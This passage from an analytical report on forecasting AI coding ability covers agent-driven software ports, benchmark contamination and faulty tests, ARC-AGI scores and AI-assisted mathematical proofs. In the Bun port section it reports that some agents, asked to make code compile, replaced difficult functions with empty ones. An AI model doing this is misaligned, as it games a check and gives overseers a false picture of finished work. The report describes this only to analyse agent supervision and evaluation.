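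The reviewing agents saw only the proposed change, without the reasoning of the agent that wrote it, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. One found code that compiled but would have released the same memory twice.

The existing tests were essential. They were written in TypeScript, so they could check the Rust version as they had checked the Zig version. On one Linux system, they made nearly 1.4 million checks. The tests gave agents a list of separate problems and a way to tell when each was solved. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the code once everything passed, without skipping or deleting any tests.

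The port would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. The agents read about 78 billion tokens, roughly 14,500 times the length of the source, but 72 billion of those were repeat reads, which are billed at a lower price. Sumner estimates that the port would have taken three engineers who knew the code a year.

Sumner supervised the work for most of the 11 days and corrected the process when it went wrong. Two minutes into the main translation, agents sharing a copy of the repository began running commands that hid or erased each other's changes, so he changed their instructions. He changed them again later, when he asked the agents to make the code compile and some replaced difficult functions with empty ones.

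The port introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks alike in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, an agent translated a check that also updated some data. Zig had run the check in every build, but Rust leaves checks of that type out of release builds, so the update stopped happening there. In another case, an agent used 64 as a temporary value where the original had 2,048, and left a comment that a later phase would supply the real number. No later phase did, and large projects hit the lower limit.

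Claude Code has used the Rust version of Bun since June. Willison (2026) found evidence for this in his own copy of Claude Code, which contained the version number of a Bun release that wasn't yet out.

A port is easier to divide among agents than a new design because the old program determines how the parts fit together. An agent translating one file can count on the other files to keep the same functions. In a new design, one agent's decision can change what all the others have to build. Bun's port had this problem too when Sumner split the code into about 100 packages and some of them had circular dependencies. One workflow had to decide where the code should go before another could move it.

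### A compiler from an empty repository

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how, in early 2026, he had 16 agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, write a C compiler in Rust from scratch without internet access. No agent was in charge, and each claimed tasks by adding a small file to a shared folder. Every session began with an empty context, so the agents learned about the project from its code and progress notes. Over two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions costing just under $20,000 produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build Linux for three types of processor, with some help from an existing compiler.

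The work was easy to divide while hundreds of separate tests were failing. But building Linux was one large task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by having GCC, an established C compiler, compile most of the Linux files while the new compiler handled a random selection, so that different agents found different bugs. The agents had no code to port, but they did have a well-defined language, good tests and a finished compiler to compare against, none of which a team building a new product would have.

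The compiler also had serious defects:

- Its programs ran less efficiently than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off.
- Its assembler and linker, which turn compiled code into a finished program, were still unreliable.
- One part of Linux has to fit into 32 kilobytes. The agents' version was over 60, so the compiler handed that part to GCC.
- Towards the end, new features and fixes often broke existing ones, even after Carlini added stricter tests.

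At ten tokens a line, the finished compiler was about a million tokens long, the same as Opus 4.6's full window. The agents may have started breaking things because the whole program no longer fit in the window. But Bun was several times larger, and its agents still got every test to pass. They had a stronger model, more supervision and an old program to follow, so it isn't possible to tell from these two projects which of these made the difference.

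Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, summarises a review by Chris Lattner, the creator of the Swift programming language. Lattner was generally impressed and thinks rewrites and translations are becoming natural work for AI, while design grows more important and still depends on human judgment. The two projects are consistent with that view, but they differ too much to test it.

### Whether notes can replace learning on the job

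Patel's objection that models lack continual learning also underlies his dated forecast. Notes are at best an imperfect substitute for continual learning, because an agent can't write down a judgment it has no words for and may not know which details will matter later.

The rules that disappeared in Salle and colleagues' tests support Patel's argument. So does the temporary value in Bun, where the note survived but nobody acted on it. The end of the compiler project is weaker evidence. The agents broke working features despite having two weeks of notes, but this may be partly because the program had grown harder to change.

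The Bun port also provides evidence against Patel's claim. When agents kept writing empty functions, Sumner changed one instruction, and the problem stopped within hours. Few companies could correct dozens of employees that quickly. Bad summaries are limited evidence for Patel's claim because training can improve them, whereas his objection would apply even to a very good summary.

In Bun's case, however, a person noticed the mistake and worked out the lesson. The compiler's agents often kept their own lists of failed approaches, which is closer to learning from experience, but Carlini doesn't report whether the lists made later sessions more successful. Researchers could test this directly by giving an agent 20 bug reports from one private code base in sequence, once with its notes carried over and once without, and comparing its improvement with a new employee's. If the agent with notes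 improved as much as the employee, Patel's objection would be much weaker for this type of work.

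## Telling skill on unseen problems from memory of seen ones

In March 2023, the engineer Horace He tweeted that GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released, had solved ten of ten programming problems from before 2021 but none of ten recent ones. The problems were from the easiest category on Codeforces, a website for programming contests. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) quotes the tweet in its references.

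Luck can't explain the split. If GPT-4 had solved ten of the twenty problems for reasons unrelated to their age, the chance that these were exactly the ten old ones would be 1 in 184,756. Horace He suspected that the old problems had been in the training data, which ended in September 2021. But the recent problems might have been harder. *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* describes a test that used only problems from 2021, in which GPT-4 regularly solved easy ones published before 5 September and none published after 12 September. Difficulty doesn't explain that drop, because contest problems don't get that much harder in a week. GPT-4 also produced a link to a problem's contest when given the problem's title, without internet access.

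GPT-4 had therefore memorised at least parts of the solutions. But OpenAI had used recent problems for its published Codeforces result, so the memorisation doesn't mean that result was inflated. Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) point out in *LiveCodeBench* that GPT-4's rating was 392, in the bottom 5%.

### What counts as contamination

A test problem is contaminated for a model if the problem or its solution was in that model's training data. Roberts and colleagues use a wider definition that includes similar problems. They treat memorisation separately, as a model's ability to reproduce training data almost exactly.

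If the retailer had published the code containing its invoice bug, along with the repair, a later model might reproduce the repair from memory, and its success would be no evidence about the next bug. If the training data instead contained a near copy, such as the same confusion of local and universal time in another company's code, a model that adapted it successfully could probably handle other bugs that have near copies. If the training data contained only other kinds of date bugs, the model would have to work out the repair itself, and success would be evidence of skill on unseen problems of a familiar type.

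A forecast about new work should exclude success on problems the model has already seen, because work that hasn't been done yet has no solution to memorize. Near copies of seen problems are harder to judge. Ideally, they would be about as common in the test as in the work being forecast. Much commercial software repeats familiar patterns, so a test without near copies would underestimate how useful an agent is for that work. The retailer's private rule language has no near copies, so a test full of them would overestimate the agent there.

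*GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* notes that nobody has an objective rule for how similar a test problem can be to training data before it counts as seen. OpenAI's check for GPT-4 took three strings of 50 characters from each test problem and searched the training data for them. This check could miss a copy with different names and numbers. The files of BIG-bench, a large public benchmark, contain a marker string so that developers can filter them out, but they still ended up in GPT-4's training data.

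### Comparing old problems with new ones

LiveCodeBench makes Horace He's comparison routine. Jain and colleagues collected 511 problems published on the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces between May 2023 and May 2024, and recorded the date of each. Testers then score a model only on problems that appeared after its training data ended, or after its release if the developer doesn't disclose that date. GPT-4o did considerably worse on LeetCode problems published from November 2023 onward, when its training data ended. A DeepSeek model's score dropped similarly on problems published from its release in September 2023 onward.

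The method assumes that a problem is new on the day it appears. A LeetCode problem may have circulated as an interview question before then, so the date only rules out the model having seen an exact copy from the site. The method also assumes that old and new problems are equally hard. If contests become harder, scores fall even for a model that has memorised nothing, and if they become easier, scores may not fall for a model that has memorised old problems.

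Roberts and colleagues looked for a pattern that difficulty alone wouldn't produce. They counted how often each Codeforces problem appeared on GitHub, where many programmers post their solutions. For problems from before GPT-4's training cutoff, the model's odds of passing a test case rose by 4.5% with each unit of the logarithm of this count. For later problems, they found no relationship. GPT-4 also did worse on harder problems on both sides of the cutoff, so memory alone doesn't explain its results. On Project Euler, a site with mathematical programming puzzles, it solved none of the 73 problems published after the cutoff.

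A plain before-and-after comparison can still falsely suggest memorisation. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) tested five leading models on forecasts of real events, using only questions settled after each model's training data ended, so none could have memorised an outcome. Four of the five nevertheless did better on the older of these questions and would have failed the usual contamination check, probably because their general knowledge was more up to date for those questions.

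Two of their remedies also work for programming. One is to look for a sudden drop in scores at the training cutoff, as in the September 2021 test of GPT-4, because difficulty and general knowledge change gradually. The other is to compare the model with a clean one, whose training ended before any of the problems appeared. Suppose the model under test scores 70% on old problems and 50% on new ones, while the clean model scores 40% and 30%. The clean model's 10-point drop can't come from contamination, so contamination would explain only about 10 points of the tested model's 20-point drop. This assumes that harder problems lower both models' scores by the same number of points, which is doubtful if one model is much weaker.

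### Rewriting problems or keeping them private

Testers can also write a new version of an old benchmark, with different problems of the same style and difficulty. Researchers at Scale AI did this in 2024 for GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. Some models scored several points lower on the new set, GSM1k, while the leading models scored about the same on both. The two sets must match closely, because if the new one is slightly harder, a model that never saw the old problems can look as if it had memorized them. Jain and colleagues found a similar gap in programming. Some models, mostly fine-tuned open ones, did well on HumanEval, an older set of short exercises, but not on the newer problems in LiveCodeBench.

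An easier test keeps the old problems and changes their names and numbers. Researchers at Apple did this in 2024 with GSM-Symbolic, which turns GSM8K problems into templates. Scores fell, and they fell more when the numbers changed than when the names did. A model that has memorised only the final answer will fail the altered problem, but one that has memorised the steps can fill in the new numbers. The test therefore misses much of the benefit a model gets from having seen near copies. It can also wrongly suggest memorisation if the new numbers make the arithmetic harder. Sensitivity to wording can also disappear quickly. *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* mentions a business-school exam question that GPT-3.5 got wrong after small changes, and a commenter there reported that GPT-4 answered it correctly every time.

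The last method is to keep the problems private. This works only if nobody leaks them, but testing a commercial model usually means sending the problems to its developer's servers. Roberts and colleagues expect private sets to work only for a limited time and to be expensive to replace. Outsiders also can't check whether private problems are sound, which is a serious drawback because auditors have found flawed problems in public sets.

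### New contest problems up to 2026

Programming contests regularly provide problems that contestants haven't seen. In little more than three years, AI systems went from failing on such problems, as GPT-4 did, to beating the best humans. The table combines results from two articles in The Decoder, *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) and *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025), and from Ginsburg (2026), *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*. The IOI is the international olympiad for school students, and the ICPC is the main contest for universities.

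| Contest | AI result | Compared with humans |
|---|---|---|
| IOI 2024 | OpenAI narrowly missed bronze | 49th percentile |
| IOI 2025 | OpenAI reached gold level | Behind 5 of 330 contestants |
| ICPC World Finals 2025 | OpenAI solved 12 of 12 problems, Google 10 | OpenAI would have come first |
| AtCoder World Tour Finals 2026 | OpenAI solved 5 of 5 problems, for 8,300 points | Best human had 4,300 points |
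| IOI 2026 | Ginsburg's system scored 535.4 of 600 | Best human had 498.27 |

In June 2025, *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025), for which Olympiad medallists analysed failed solutions line by line, questioned reports that models outperformed elite programmers. That doubt has not lasted, because at AtCoder in July 2026 OpenAI's system, without internet access, solved two problems that none of the 12 human finalists could, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). The system took about three hours to solve one of the five problems and longer to solve another. OpenAI sponsored the event, but that doesn't explain its system's lead of 4,000 points.

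Recalling published solutions can't account for these results. Google DeepMind (2025) said the ICPC requires "novel solutions to problems never seen before", and the individual problems were indeed new, but their type was very familiar. Ginsburg used 22,000 selected contest problems to train two of Nvidia's Nemotron models. Training raised the smaller model's score on the IOI 2025 problems from 130 to 291 points. A procedure that repeatedly generated, tested and revised solutions raised it further, to 468, above the gold threshold of 438.3.

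The 2026 result is stronger evidence than the 2025 scores, because Ginsburg ran the system during the contest under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions. The gold threshold was also much lower in 2026, at 361.12, which suggests that the problems were harder for people. A forecaster can assume that leading systems solve new contest problems at the level of the best humans. The result is weaker evidence about the retailer's rule language, because nobody has 22,000 practice problems for it.

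### What OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified

Fixing bugs in an existing code base is closer to most software jobs, and SWE-bench Verified became the standard test of it. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, takes issues from 12 open-source Python projects and pairs each with the code change that resolved it. The agent gets the issue and the code from before the change, but not the tests. It passes if its change makes the failing tests pass without breaking any others.

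Many of these tasks were unclear or had unfair tests. OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of them, with three people checking each, and in August 2024 published 500 as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o solved about a third of the 500 at the time. A year later the best score was 74.9%, but over the next six months it rose only to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) examines whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks.

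The audit covered 138 problems that o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%, or 82 problems:

- In 35.5% of the 138, the tests insisted on details of one particular solution. For pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the issue never mentioned. A correct fix that used another name failed.
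- In 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the issue didn't describe. One issue in SymPy, a mathematics library, described a single bug, but its tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had a variety of faults.

These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that o3 often failed. But the 82 problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, so an agent that can't solve them without extra information can't score above 83.6%. The best models were already close to that.

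Some models did have extra information. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, needed a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue didn't clearly require. GPT-5.2's reasoning correctly suggested that Django might have added this parameter around version 4.1. The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, slightly more than the best score rose over those six months. But memory may not have caused that rise, since earlier models may have solved some of the same tasks.

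OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models about every task, using up to 15 turns to find out what they remembered. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix for one issue from a fragment of that issue. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of an issue and its fix when given the task's identifier. GPT-5 had access to the real fix while asking, so OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much.

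All three models had clearly seen some of the tasks. OpenAI published no estimate of how many tasks they had seen, so its conclusion that higher scores increasingly reflect exposure is plausible but unmeasured. The evidence of faulty tests is stronger. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning had found fewer and milder cases of contamination and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

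### SWE-bench Pro and fresh issues

In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew that recommendation as well. SWE-bench Pro has longer tasks, from public and private code bases. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for review. Agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the 731), and a separate team of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%).

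Besides overly strict tests and missing requirements, the reviewers found misleading instructions and tests so lenient that incomplete fixes could pass. Lenient tests raise scores, while the other faults lower them. By the engineers' count, only 65.9% of the tasks are sound, so a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least 14.4% of all tasks despite a fault. Lenient tests were the most common complaint for only 9.4% of all tasks. On the other faulty tasks it passed, the model may have been lucky, worked out an unstated requirement from the surrounding code, or remembered it.

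Even so, the faults can't explain the whole rise. Under the least favourable assumptions, the first model passed only sound tasks and the latest model passed every broken one. Their success rates on the sound tasks would then be 35% and 70%, so success on these tasks would still have about doubled in eight months. The calculation assumes that the engineers identified the broken tasks correctly, and it doesn't correct for contamination.

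SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live apply LiveCodeBench's approach to repositories by continually adding new issues. New issues reduce the risk of contamination, but their tests can still reject valid solutions, because developers write them to check one particular code change. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write tasks specifically for testing models. This would also avoid another problem with public issues, whose descriptions often leave out the long discussions in which people settled what the change should do.

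### Correcting a score and a trend

When a forecaster has an estimate of how many test problems a model has seen, the score is easy to correct. Let $s$ be the share of problems seen, $m$ the success rate on those and $u$ the success rate on unseen ones. The overall score $S$ is:

$$S = sm + (1 - s)u$$

Solving for $u$ gives:

$$u = \frac{S - sm}{1 - s}$$

Suppose a model solves 70 of 100 problems, 40 of which it has seen before. If it solves all 40 of those, it must have solved 30 of the other 60, so its success rate on unseen problems is 50%. If it solves only 80% of the problems it has seen, it must have solved 38 of the other 60, or 63%. Assuming perfect memory therefore gives the lowest estimate of its success rate on unseen problems.

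Usually nobody outside the developer knows $s$. A score of 70% is then compatible with any success rate on unseen problems from zero to 70%. The rate is zero if the model has seen 70% of the test and can't solve the rest, and 70% if it has seen none of the test. Adding more test problems of the same kind doesn't narrow the range. Zhang and Stadie prove a similar result for forecasts of past events, where nobody can tell from the scores alone how much memory has inflated them.

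People tend to copy a public benchmark's problems and discuss the solutions over time, so newer models may have seen more of them. The table shows four successive models that each solve 50% of unseen problems and 100% of seen ones.

| Model | Share of problems seen | Success on unseen problems | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| B | 20% | 50% | 60% |
| C | 40% | 50% | 70% |
| D | 60% | 50% | 80% |

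Someone who extended this line would expect the next model to score 90% and the one after it 100%, although ability on new problems hasn't changed. Scores can also hide improvement. If a developer filters the benchmark out of its training data, so that the seen share falls from 40% to zero, while success on unseen problems rises from 50% to 70%, the score stays at 70%.

Time horizons are even more sensitive. Take a model with a true 50% horizon of one hour and METR's average slope, and suppose it has seen 40% of the tasks at every length. To succeed on half of all tasks, it needs to solve only 10 of every 60 unseen ones, or one in six. According to the formula for the horizon at other success rates, it can do that at a length of:

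$$1 \text{ hour} \times (6 - 1)^{1/0.87} \approx 6.4 \text{ hours}$$

That is 2.7 doublings too many, or almost 11 months of progress at four months per doubling. A constant share of seen problems would not change the measured doubling time, but if the share rose from zero to 40% within a year, a true doubling time of four months would appear to be about two months. Nobody has found exposure on that scale in METR's tasks, but far less would be enough to distort a trend measured over a single year.

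## Tests built from new problems

Even a test made entirely of new problems can be misleading, because developers can train a model on thousands of similar ones. Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that with enough built-in knowledge or training data, developers can give a system any level of skill at a task they know in advance. A person who plays chess well must be good at learning, since nobody is born knowing chess, but a chess program may owe all its skill to its programmers.

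Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had. Testing this requires tasks that nobody could have prepared for and that rely only on knowledge everyone has. He accepts that an ordinary skill test is enough when the system only has to do the tested task. For software, his definition matters when a job differs from what the developers trained the system to do, as with the retailer's private rule language.

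### From coloured grids to games

Chollet's test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of input and output grids, and the solver has to work out the rule and produce the whole output grid for a new input. In an invented example, every input contains several empty boxes and one loose coloured cell, and in every output that cell's colour fills the largest box. The puzzles require no language or facts about the world, only basic ideas such as that a closed outline has an inside. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve one, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

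The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It has the same format, but its puzzles combine several rules, and people need about five minutes for each. In the invented example, a symbol in the corner might determine whether to fill the largest or smallest box.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple games on a 64-by-64 grid. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. In a game version of the example, the player might press keys until a box moved, notice that boxes take the colour of cells they touch, and discover only when the level ended that the goal was to fill the largest box. In later levels, the player has to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

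The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 private, half of them for testing commercial models. The private games are harder and mostly work differently from the public ones. The designers considered two games too similar if a single program half as long as two separate programs could solve both.

An agent's score depends on how many actions it needs. If people typically complete a level in $h$ actions and the agent takes $a$, it scores:

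$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

Extra credit for beating people is capped. Each game's score is an average weighted by level number, so level 2 counts twice as much as level 1 and level 3 three times as much, and an unfinished level scores zero. An agent that completes all five levels of a game with twice as many actions as people scores 25%. If it completes only the first two levels at that pace, it scores 5%. Progress therefore looks more sudden than it is, because very different weak performances all score near zero and halving the number of actions quadruples the score.

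The foundation states that humans score 100%. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it if at least two testers completed every level. This shows that people can solve every game, but not that a typical person would. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

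### How the scores rose

The table includes results from *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize (2025) and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Date | Version | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1 | Best competition entry | About 20% |
| 2024 | 1 | Best competition entry | 53.5% |
| December 2024 | 1 | OpenAI's o3, preview version | 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computation |
| May 2025 | 2 | Leading models | About 3% |
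| Late 2025 | 2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| Late 2025 | 2 | Poetiq's system, built on Gemini 3 Pro | 54% |
| July 2026 | 2 | Best model | Over 90% |
| March 2026 | 3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | 3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| September 2026 | 3 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | 3 | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's memory features | 99.9% |

ARC Prize verifies the official scores itself on private tasks. It calls the set for commercial models "semi-private" because some tasks could leak during testing.

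Scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed low while language models grew much larger. The 2020 competition winner searched by brute force through combinations of handwritten operations. In 2024 the best competition entries trained further on each puzzle's examples, and o3 reasoned at length before answering. Models that answer without such reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, which suggests that size alone did not solve the test.

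The o3 result cost roughly $2,000 a task, according to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), a summary of a talk show. A year later, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 37.6% on the harder second version of ARC-AGI for $2.20 a task. Poetiq scored higher, at $30 a task.

In the same summary, co-founder Mike Knoop argues that the tests have predictive power, since AI systems began to do well on the first version when reasoning models appeared and on the second when coding agents became capable in late 2025. The first match in timing is convincing, but the second is looser, because the best verified score ARC Prize reported in late 2025 was 54%, and scores above 90% came months later. Two matches, both pointed out afterwards, are also too few to establish that a high score on the third version predicts anything about software.

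### Two harnesses, two scores

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. In the standard one, Astra keeps only the notes it writes. The other, the "Provider Adapter", preserves the model's private reasoning between actions and compacts the conversation when it gets long. The table gives the score and total cost at each reasoning level.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
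|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

OpenAI had found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol in July. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and using compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output tokens to a sixth.

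Neither feature contains any information about the games, so the ability to work out the rules must come from the model, which needs memory to use that ability over hundreds of actions. With reasoning set to "none", the model's score still rises from 35.2% to 96.7%. If "none" means that the model produces no private reasoning, there is little reasoning to preserve, and most of that gain would come from a better record of what happened in the game.

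A harness can also raise scores on one game without helping on others. ARC Prize had researchers build harnesses with access to only three public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. In a variant of one game, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. In another game, the model scored 0% with and without it. The harness probably helped only where the human strategies built into it suited the game. The Provider Adapter's gain is more general, because it holds across the private games.

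Astra could have got its standard score of 62.7% by completing every level with 26% more actions than people, so the score doesn't mean that it failed 37% of the games. For a forecaster, the standard score is the better measure of progress between models. The 99.9% is closer to what users get, because OpenAI's products use the same memory features. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including the site's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%.

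### Why the scores rose

A better scaffold can't explain the rise from 0.5% to 62.7%, because those scores came from minimal harnesses without special memory features. A bigger budget doesn't explain it well either. In the standard harness, Astra's highest-scoring run also cost the least, since a model that reasons more before each action can finish in fewer actions. With the Provider Adapter, changing the reasoning effort hardly affected the score. The runs were still expensive compared with people. If the best run covered the 55 semi-private games once, it cost about $340 per game, while human testers received about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

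Training aimed at the format is harder to rule out. A developer can have a model invent and solve millions of puzzles, check the answers with a program, and train on the reasoning that succeeded. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened with the first two versions of ARC, deliberately or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC assigns those colours to those numbers, but the prompt didn't mention ARC or any colours. The model had evidently been trained on ARC data, but this doesn't show how much that training raised its score.

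Developers had six months before Astra's release to build imitations of the third version's games and train models on them. It is unknown whether OpenAI did so, and ARC Prize's report on Astra does not address the question. The private games limit how much such training could help, because each has its own rules. But a model that had played a million small grid games might have learned good habits for exploring them, and Chollet would credit that skill to the training rather than to intelligence. *PotARCin* (2026) proposes also testing whether a model that has inferred a rule in an ARC-AGI-1 task can use it in closely related tasks.

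Records of Astra's play are evidence of a more general skill. It wrote compact notes on positions, rules and planned moves in a shorthand it made up for each game. In a separate harness that let it run code, it wrote software for the games. For a maze with guards and patrols, it built a route finder, added rules for combat and patrols, and wrote a script that compared its predictions with what happened.

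With the Provider Adapter, it needed fewer actions than the typical successful human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize found that once leading models work out a game's rules, they are usually about as efficient as people. It had expected models to keep needing many more actions than people even after they could complete the games.

ARC Prize calls Astra's result a "step-function change" and meaningful progress towards generalisation, but not artificial general intelligence. It notes that the games are small, always respond to an action in the same way and have fixed goals. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects more broadly that Chollet's approach risks measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. This is a reason not to treat either the 0.5% score from March 2026 or the current 99.9% as a measure of how well models can learn new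 things in general.

### Problems nobody had solved

FrontierMath, from Epoch AI, consists of original mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. At its launch in 2024, Epoch AI reported that models solved less than 2% of them. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on Tier 4, a later and harder set. However, the people who wrote the problems already knew the answers, and OpenAI had supported the benchmark's creation.

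Open problems have no known answers that could have leaked. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 statements based on questions posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who keeps the main catalogue of Erdős problems, chose the ones he considered most difficult and significant. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per problem, with no internet access and a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

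Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Epoch then made more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying setups, which brought the total to five solved problems at a cost of more than $220,000. Astra solved the original two in all ten attempts, and the other three in four of ten. It failed in all 172 attempts at the rest, so repeating attempts would probably not have solved many more. METR found the same split in success rates among tasks of similar length.

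Having to use Lean makes the benchmark harder than ordinary mathematics. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem, on how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane, filled 18 pages. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the paper could cite. Astra may therefore have found arguments that it couldn't formalise within the budget.

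By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. These results showed within two months that Astra's 3% was not the limit of what AI could do. But the 17 solutions don't provide a success rate. Epoch had noted in September that companies disclose little about how they get such results, including how many problems they tried and how much computing power they used.

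The autumn's other announcements differ in how thoroughly outsiders have checked them.

| Result | Announced by | Evidence that it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids (September 2026) | OpenAI | OpenAI formulated its results in Lean |
| More than 700 proofs (October) | OpenAI | Many have Lean proofs; OpenAI says the others could contain errors |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, with Claude | Two Lean organisations certified the statement and the proof |
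| Generalised Riemann hypothesis (November) | Alpöge, with Claude | The certificate does not cover it |
| VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem (November) | Anthropic | Announcement only, as reported by thezvi |

The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. Alpöge released his proof on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative declared both the statement and the proof correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the two groups ran several independent proof checkers on an exported copy, so that no malicious code in the original files could interfere.

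A correct proof of this size doesn't show that Claude can do such work alone. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made advances that went beyond his grasp of some of the mathematics. It also cites the mathematician James Maynard as saying that no human yet fully understands the proof. According to thezvi, Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, which may make it easier to study.

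The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that in September, hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster posted progress he and Alpöge had made. They had Lean-verified proofs of the three results they published, and held back another, on a variant of the Navier–Stokes equations, because its check had not finished.

### From games and proofs to software

*ARC-AGI-3* says current reasoning models can automate a field under two conditions. The model must know enough about the field, and there must be an exact way to check the answers. Mathematics in Lean meets both. Models start the games with almost no prior knowledge of them, so Astra's success suggests that the first condition is less strict than the foundation thought in the spring, at least for small systems that an agent can explore freely.

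The retailer's rule language is partly such a system. An agent that didn't know that a date range excludes its last day could write a rule for 1 to 31 March, run it on an invoice from 31 March and see that the rule didn't apply. Astra learned the games in much the same way. If an agent can run experiments and thinks of the right one, the unfamiliar language is a smaller obstacle than it would be for an agent that only reads the code. Some systems don't allow this, such as a refund system where an experiment would send refunds to customers.

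The games don't state their goals, but the end of a level confirms that the player has found the right one. When the retailer's agent recalculates invoices that the finance department had agreed to leave alone, nothing in the code shows that it has misunderstood the job. The correction may come weeks later or not at all.

A formal proof can't establish what the code should do. Leonardo de Moura began Lean at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that code is correct, and an agent could in principle use it to prove that the repaired invoice code meets a written specification. The Riemann proof was quick to certify partly because Lean's mathematics library already contained a statement of the hypothesis to check it against. The retailer has no such reference for which date counts for tax. If someone specifies the wrong date, the code could be proved to meet the specification and still use the wrong date.

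OpenAI's figures suggest that these differences matter. A month after Astra nearly reached the maximum score on ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's agents were still failing at more than half of the company's internal research tasks of two to four hours. An agent can evidently learn an unfamiliar game faster than most people and still fail at ordinary work that takes half a day. The research tasks differ from the games in length, size and the knowledge they require, so unclear goals may not be the main reason for the failures.

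## Task complexity and the accumulation of errors

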